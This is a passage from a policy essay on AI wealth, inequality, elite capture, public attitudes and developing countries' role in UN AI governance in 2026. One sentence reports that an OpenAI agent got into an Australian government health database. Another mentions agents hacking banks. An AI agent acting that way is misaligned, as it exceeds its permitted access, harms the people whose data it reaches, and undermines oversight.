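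In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ben Ansell and David Samuels reject the starting point of both theories. They argue that the rich have usually feared the state more than they feared the poor. Income inequality often rises because new industrial and commercial groups are getting rich, and these groups demand parliaments and courts to protect their property from the old rulers. In data going back to the nineteenth century, they found that unequal incomes went with moves towards democracy, while unequal land ownership went with the reverse.

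In Ansell and Samuels's theory, it matters how an economy's rich hold their wealth. Founders who built AI businesses in a country run by landowners might press for independent courts and predictable rules, although these would protect property first and the public only incidentally. American courts already protect a family fortune held in New York shares, so the family has less reason to ask for better institutions at home. Ansell and Samuels did not study wealth held abroad, so the point about the family is an inference.

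The historical record fits none of these theories well. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman (2012) examined each move to and from democracy between 1980 and 2000. They found conflict between rich and poor in just over half of the moves towards democracy, many of them in very unequal countries. Such conflict drove fewer than a third of the returns to dictatorship. Today elected leaders more often weaken democracy from within, by taking over courts and the press. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes (2025) found that income inequality is one of the strongest predictors of where this happens, even in rich and long-established democracies. Their result is a correlation across countries and doesn't show whether inequality from AI would have the same effect.

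### Inequality that voters don't respond to

Contrary to the table's assumptions, voters often don't know how unequal their country is and often don't want higher taxes when inequality rises. Lane Kenworthy and Leslie McCall (2008) compared eight rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s and found little sign that rising inequality increased demand for redistribution. In an American experiment by Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues (2015), people who received information about inequality became much more worried about it but hardly changed their views on taxes and benefits. Low trust in government explains part of this. The exception was the estate tax, the American tax on large inheritances, for which support doubled when people learned how few families pay it.

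Vladimir Gimpelson and Daniel Treisman (2018) found that people in many countries misjudge how unequal their society is, and that demand for redistribution follows perceived inequality and has little to do with actual inequality. This matters for AI wealth, which may be even less visible than other wealth. When rich families hide money abroad, their recorded share of wealth can stay flat while their true share rises, and voters are unlikely to react to a rise that official statistics miss.

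Concentrated gains from AI could make people distrust government in general, even if they lead to neither a revolt nor a tax. That distrust would make any rule harder to keep, including rules that have nothing to do with money.

### Owners who shape the rules

Economists call it elite capture when a small, rich group turns public rules or spending to its own advantage. The best-documented case in a developing economy is Tunisia under President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who was overthrown in 2011. The state then confiscated his family's businesses, which allowed Bob Rijkers, Caroline Freund and Antonio Nucifora (2017) to match 220 of them with official records. The firms made about a fifth of all private-sector profits while employing around 1% of private-sector workers. They profited from regulation, doing best in industries where companies needed a government permit or where the law kept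 foreign investors out. Such restrictions were more common in the industries the family had entered.

AI could offer similar opportunities, because a licence to run a data centre or process citizens' health records is valuable if only two companies have one, and governments can justify requiring it on safety grounds. Elite capture may therefore add AI rules as well as remove them. A country could end up with a law that is strict on paper but mainly protects politically connected companies from competition.

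In richer countries, the better-known worry is that owners of AI companies will block rules. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for the largest AI models in the EU's AI Act. Mistral, a Paris developer of such models, had lobbied against the duties. One of its advisers and shareholders was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. The lobbying changed the negotiations, but the Act still passed with binding duties.

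Milanovic thinks the founders of today's AI companies differ from earlier industrialists because they are ready to use political power to create the kind of society they like. He believes they would replace much of political life with technical decisions. Trammell and Patel worry more generally that concentrated ownership of capital brings concentrated political and military power. Both arguments are about where power might go, and neither includes measurements.

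The existing measurements come from the United States. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes and concluded that the preferences of rich Americans and business groups influenced the outcome, while those of average citizens had almost no independent effect. But Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the data and found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about nine policies in ten. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, barely more often than chance.

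Where the rich keep their AI wealth affects which rules they would fight. A Kenyan family with $10 million in American AI shares has almost nothing to lose from a Kenyan safety law, because Kenya is a tiny part of those companies' market. The family would care much more about a law that made it declare foreign assets. By contrast, the Nairobi bank in the earlier example keeps 40 cents of every $1.60 it saves in clerks' wages. If a new law required people to check the AI's loan decisions, and the checking cost a fifth of the wages saved, the bank would lose 32 of those 40 cents, so its owners would probably lobby hard against the law.

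Foreign owners can also act through their governments. In June 2025, Canada dropped its tax on the revenue of large digital companies the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump had broken off trade talks over the tax. Most developing countries have less bargaining power than Canada, so even a rule with broad support among their voters might not survive a threat of tariffs.

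### Workers who lose

Automation has already changed how people vote. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Robots may already have pushed some workers out of the jobs they would otherwise have had, so the researchers estimated which occupations a person of a given age, sex, education and region would probably have held before robots were introduced. To measure exposure, they combined these estimates with how automatable those occupations are and how fast the country was installing robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to immigration and globalisation.

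Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 had grown more in US areas with more robots. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if the use of robots had not increased in the years before the election. Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so many other small changes would also have reversed the results.

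These voters were choosing governments that would decide many issues, not a policy on robots. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump told the UN that his country would have no part in what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Workers who feel threatened by machines may thus help to elect leaders who oppose international rules on them. But a politician could just as easily win the same votes by promising to restrict AI, and then these workers would make strict rules more durable.

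Technology also creates contented voters. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll (2022) followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and found that computers at work raised the pay of people with middle and higher levels of education, who then became more likely to vote, and to vote for the Conservatives or the party in power. If the projections by Rockall and colleagues are right, the educated workers who kept British politics stable could lose from AI. In poorer countries, office workers are a small group, but they live in capital cities, and many have relatives who depend on their pay.

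People may also fail to connect their losses with the technology. In *No Rage Against the Machines*, an American survey experiment by Baobao Zhang, participants who read about the threat of automation did not change their views on redistribution, trade or immigration.

The studies of actual votes all cover rich countries with established parties and good records. In countries without these, angry people often protest in the streets. Kenya's government withdrew its 2024 tax bill about a week after young people began protests in which dozens of people died. Some protesters had used a chatbot that explained the bill's clauses in plain language. The bill had little to do with AI, but the protests show how quickly a tax can fail when people think the money will be wasted. That matters for a tax on AI services, which would raise the prices that phone users pay.

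### Attitudes to AI in richer and poorer countries

So far, people in poorer countries seem to like AI more. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. The figure was 40% in Canada and 39% in the United States. A 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that nearly three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones. Both surveys questioned people online, so in countries where many are offline, their samples contain too many young, educated city dwellers, who tend to be enthusiastic about technology everywhere.

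The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey used broader samples in 25 countries and found a less consistent pattern. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half were mainly concerned in the United States and Italy, but also in Brazil, so national income doesn't explain all of the variation. Concern was lowest in South Korea, at 16%, and was about a fifth in India. South Korea is one of the few countries whose companies have made enormous profits from AI hardware, but it differs from Brazil in so many other ways that comparing the two proves little about whether such profits reduce concern.

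Many people in poorer countries have barely formed an opinion about AI. Around half of adults in the United States, France, Germany and Japan told Pew they had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Boechat reports that 16.2% of working-age people in the Global South and 28.8% in the Global North used generative AI between April and June 2026.

Opinion of AI may worsen as more people encounter it at work. AI currently threatens few jobs in developing countries, and a medical chatbot in a village without a doctor replaces nobody. If call centres in Manila or software companies in Bangalore cut staff heavily, far more families would hear about the job losses than would suffer them. But more contact with AI doesn't always make people more worried. Within most of the countries Pew surveyed, younger people, better educated people and heavy internet users were more enthusiastic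 about AI.

Liking AI is also different from supporting rules on it. In the Melbourne study, about 70% of people thought AI needed regulation. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. An Indian government seeking an AI law would start with broad public trust. It could lose that trust through a badly handled incident or evidence that officials or their families were profiting from the companies they regulate.

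### How owning shares changes opinions

Nobody has tested whether a stake in AI makes people support AI rules. The closest evidence comes from experiments that gave people other kinds of shares. Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. *Valuing Peace* (2019) reports that the participants became more likely to vote for parties that favoured the peace process. Trading had made them more aware of how much the conflict threatened the economy.

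Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo (2021) ran a similar experiment in England, where participants received money to invest over six weeks. Those who invested in shares moved to the right on questions about fairness, personal responsibility and economic policy, apparently because they became more familiar with markets and distrusted them less.

These results suggest that small shareholders might favour rules that prevent an AI disaster, because a disaster would sink their shares, just as the Israeli voters came to favour peace. They might also oppose rules and taxes that cut AI companies' profits. A fund that gave every citizen AI shares could therefore build support for AI faster than support for regulating it. Both experiments lasted only weeks and took place in rich countries. A pension right that someone never looks at would also probably have a much weaker effect than shares they trade.

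### Governments with no stake in the gains

Suppose a country with a thousandth of the world's people would suffer a thousandth of the damage from a misused AI system. Its government could spend $2 million a year checking who rents powerful chips in its data centres. Most of the benefit would go to other countries, so the checks would pay for themselves at home only if they prevented at least $2 billion of damage worldwide each year. The government would therefore have a reason to leave enforcement to others, even if its citizens owned plenty of AI shares.

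A second reason is resentment of foreign ownership. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries being "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and said they should not simply receive standards they had no proper part in writing, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries risk depending on foreign AI, some of it trained on their own national data.

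International tax offers a precedent. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka refused to join the 2021 global minimum tax agreement, which was written mostly by rich countries. Kenya later passed its own top-up tax, so it was willing to enforce a very similar rule once it collected the revenue.

The main objection to this argument is that countries with no stake in AI profits have lately been asking for more regulation, while the country with the largest stake has resisted. In the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Joris de Mooij notes that a White House adviser warned the Security Council against letting dialogue on AI "drift toward global governance". AI can harm small states that own none of it. On the day of that meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.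 Most poor countries would find such an intrusion harder to handle. Low-income countries have six computer security response teams, compared with 500 in high-income countries, according to the World Bank figures in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Barbados, which has almost no AI industry, has gone furthest in calling for strict rules. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports that its prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants AI companies to pay if their agents hack a Barbadian bank, and wants governments to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. She would make this "a condition of the sale". A country of about 280,000 people can't by itself impose such a condition on an American company. Low-income governments may therefore support strict rules but be unable to enforce them, which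 would look much like indifference to outsiders.

### What developing countries asked for and received

In the UN General Assembly's 2026 general debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Developing countries have mostly asked for a part in writing the rules and for the means to use and test AI themselves. The table compares these requests with the results by early December 2026.

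| Request | Result so far |
|---|---|
| A voice in the talks | A yearly UN dialogue open to every country |
| Independent evidence | A scientific panel of 40 experts |
| Skills and training | A UN-backed network of AI centres |
| Money | A proposed fund of $3 billion |
| Computing power | A proposal for shared regional pools of chips |
| Common safety rules | A call to develop a framework within a year |
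| Power to cut off a foreign model | The request only |

They have gained most in representation. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of those countries had never before joined any discussion on AI. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

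The scientific panel gives every government the same evidence, including those that can't afford their own experts. Its authority depends on governments believing it is neutral. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such bodies lose influence when they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The panel has already addressed poorer countries' main concern in a November brief, described in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), which advised that countries can adapt openly available models to local needs with rented computers and carefully chosen local data.

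The requests for money have achieved far less. Guterres proposed the $3 billion fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and in late November it was still a proposal. He also said at the summit that AI's future must not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires" (UN News, *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all*, 2026). In July he told the Geneva meeting that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison (UN, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The full $3 billion would equal 0.6% of that private investment and come to less than 50 cents for each person in the developing world.

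Support is also coming from outside the UN fund. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a plan by the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme to raise money for AI in Africa, starting with five countries. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. Poorer governments that feel left out of one set of rules can now join another, which strengthens their bargaining position but makes a single worldwide agreement less likely.

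At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common testing methods, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that can't put these into practice alone.

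The framework would be voluntary, which makes it easier for countries to join but also easy to ignore. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for technology, said before the summit that it was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. The framework also depends on people who may not be there to defend it, since Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

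The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that bringing poorer countries into an agreement can take both money and trade pressure. The treaty limited gases used in refrigerators to protect the ozone layer. India and China stayed out because they expected their own use to grow and the replacements were expensive. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Members also banned trade in the gases with countries that stayed outside the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member eventually ratified it.

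At Bridgetown, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed something similar to the trade ban, arguing that companies should have to accept certain safety principles before they can sell in a market. But the Montreal Protocol had advantages that AI rules lack. A few chemical companies made the gases and were developing substitutes, and the United States supported the treaty. Its members also agreed on the funding and the stricter limits at the same meeting. Under the current plan for AI, governments would have a year to develop the rules, and nobody has set a date for the fund.
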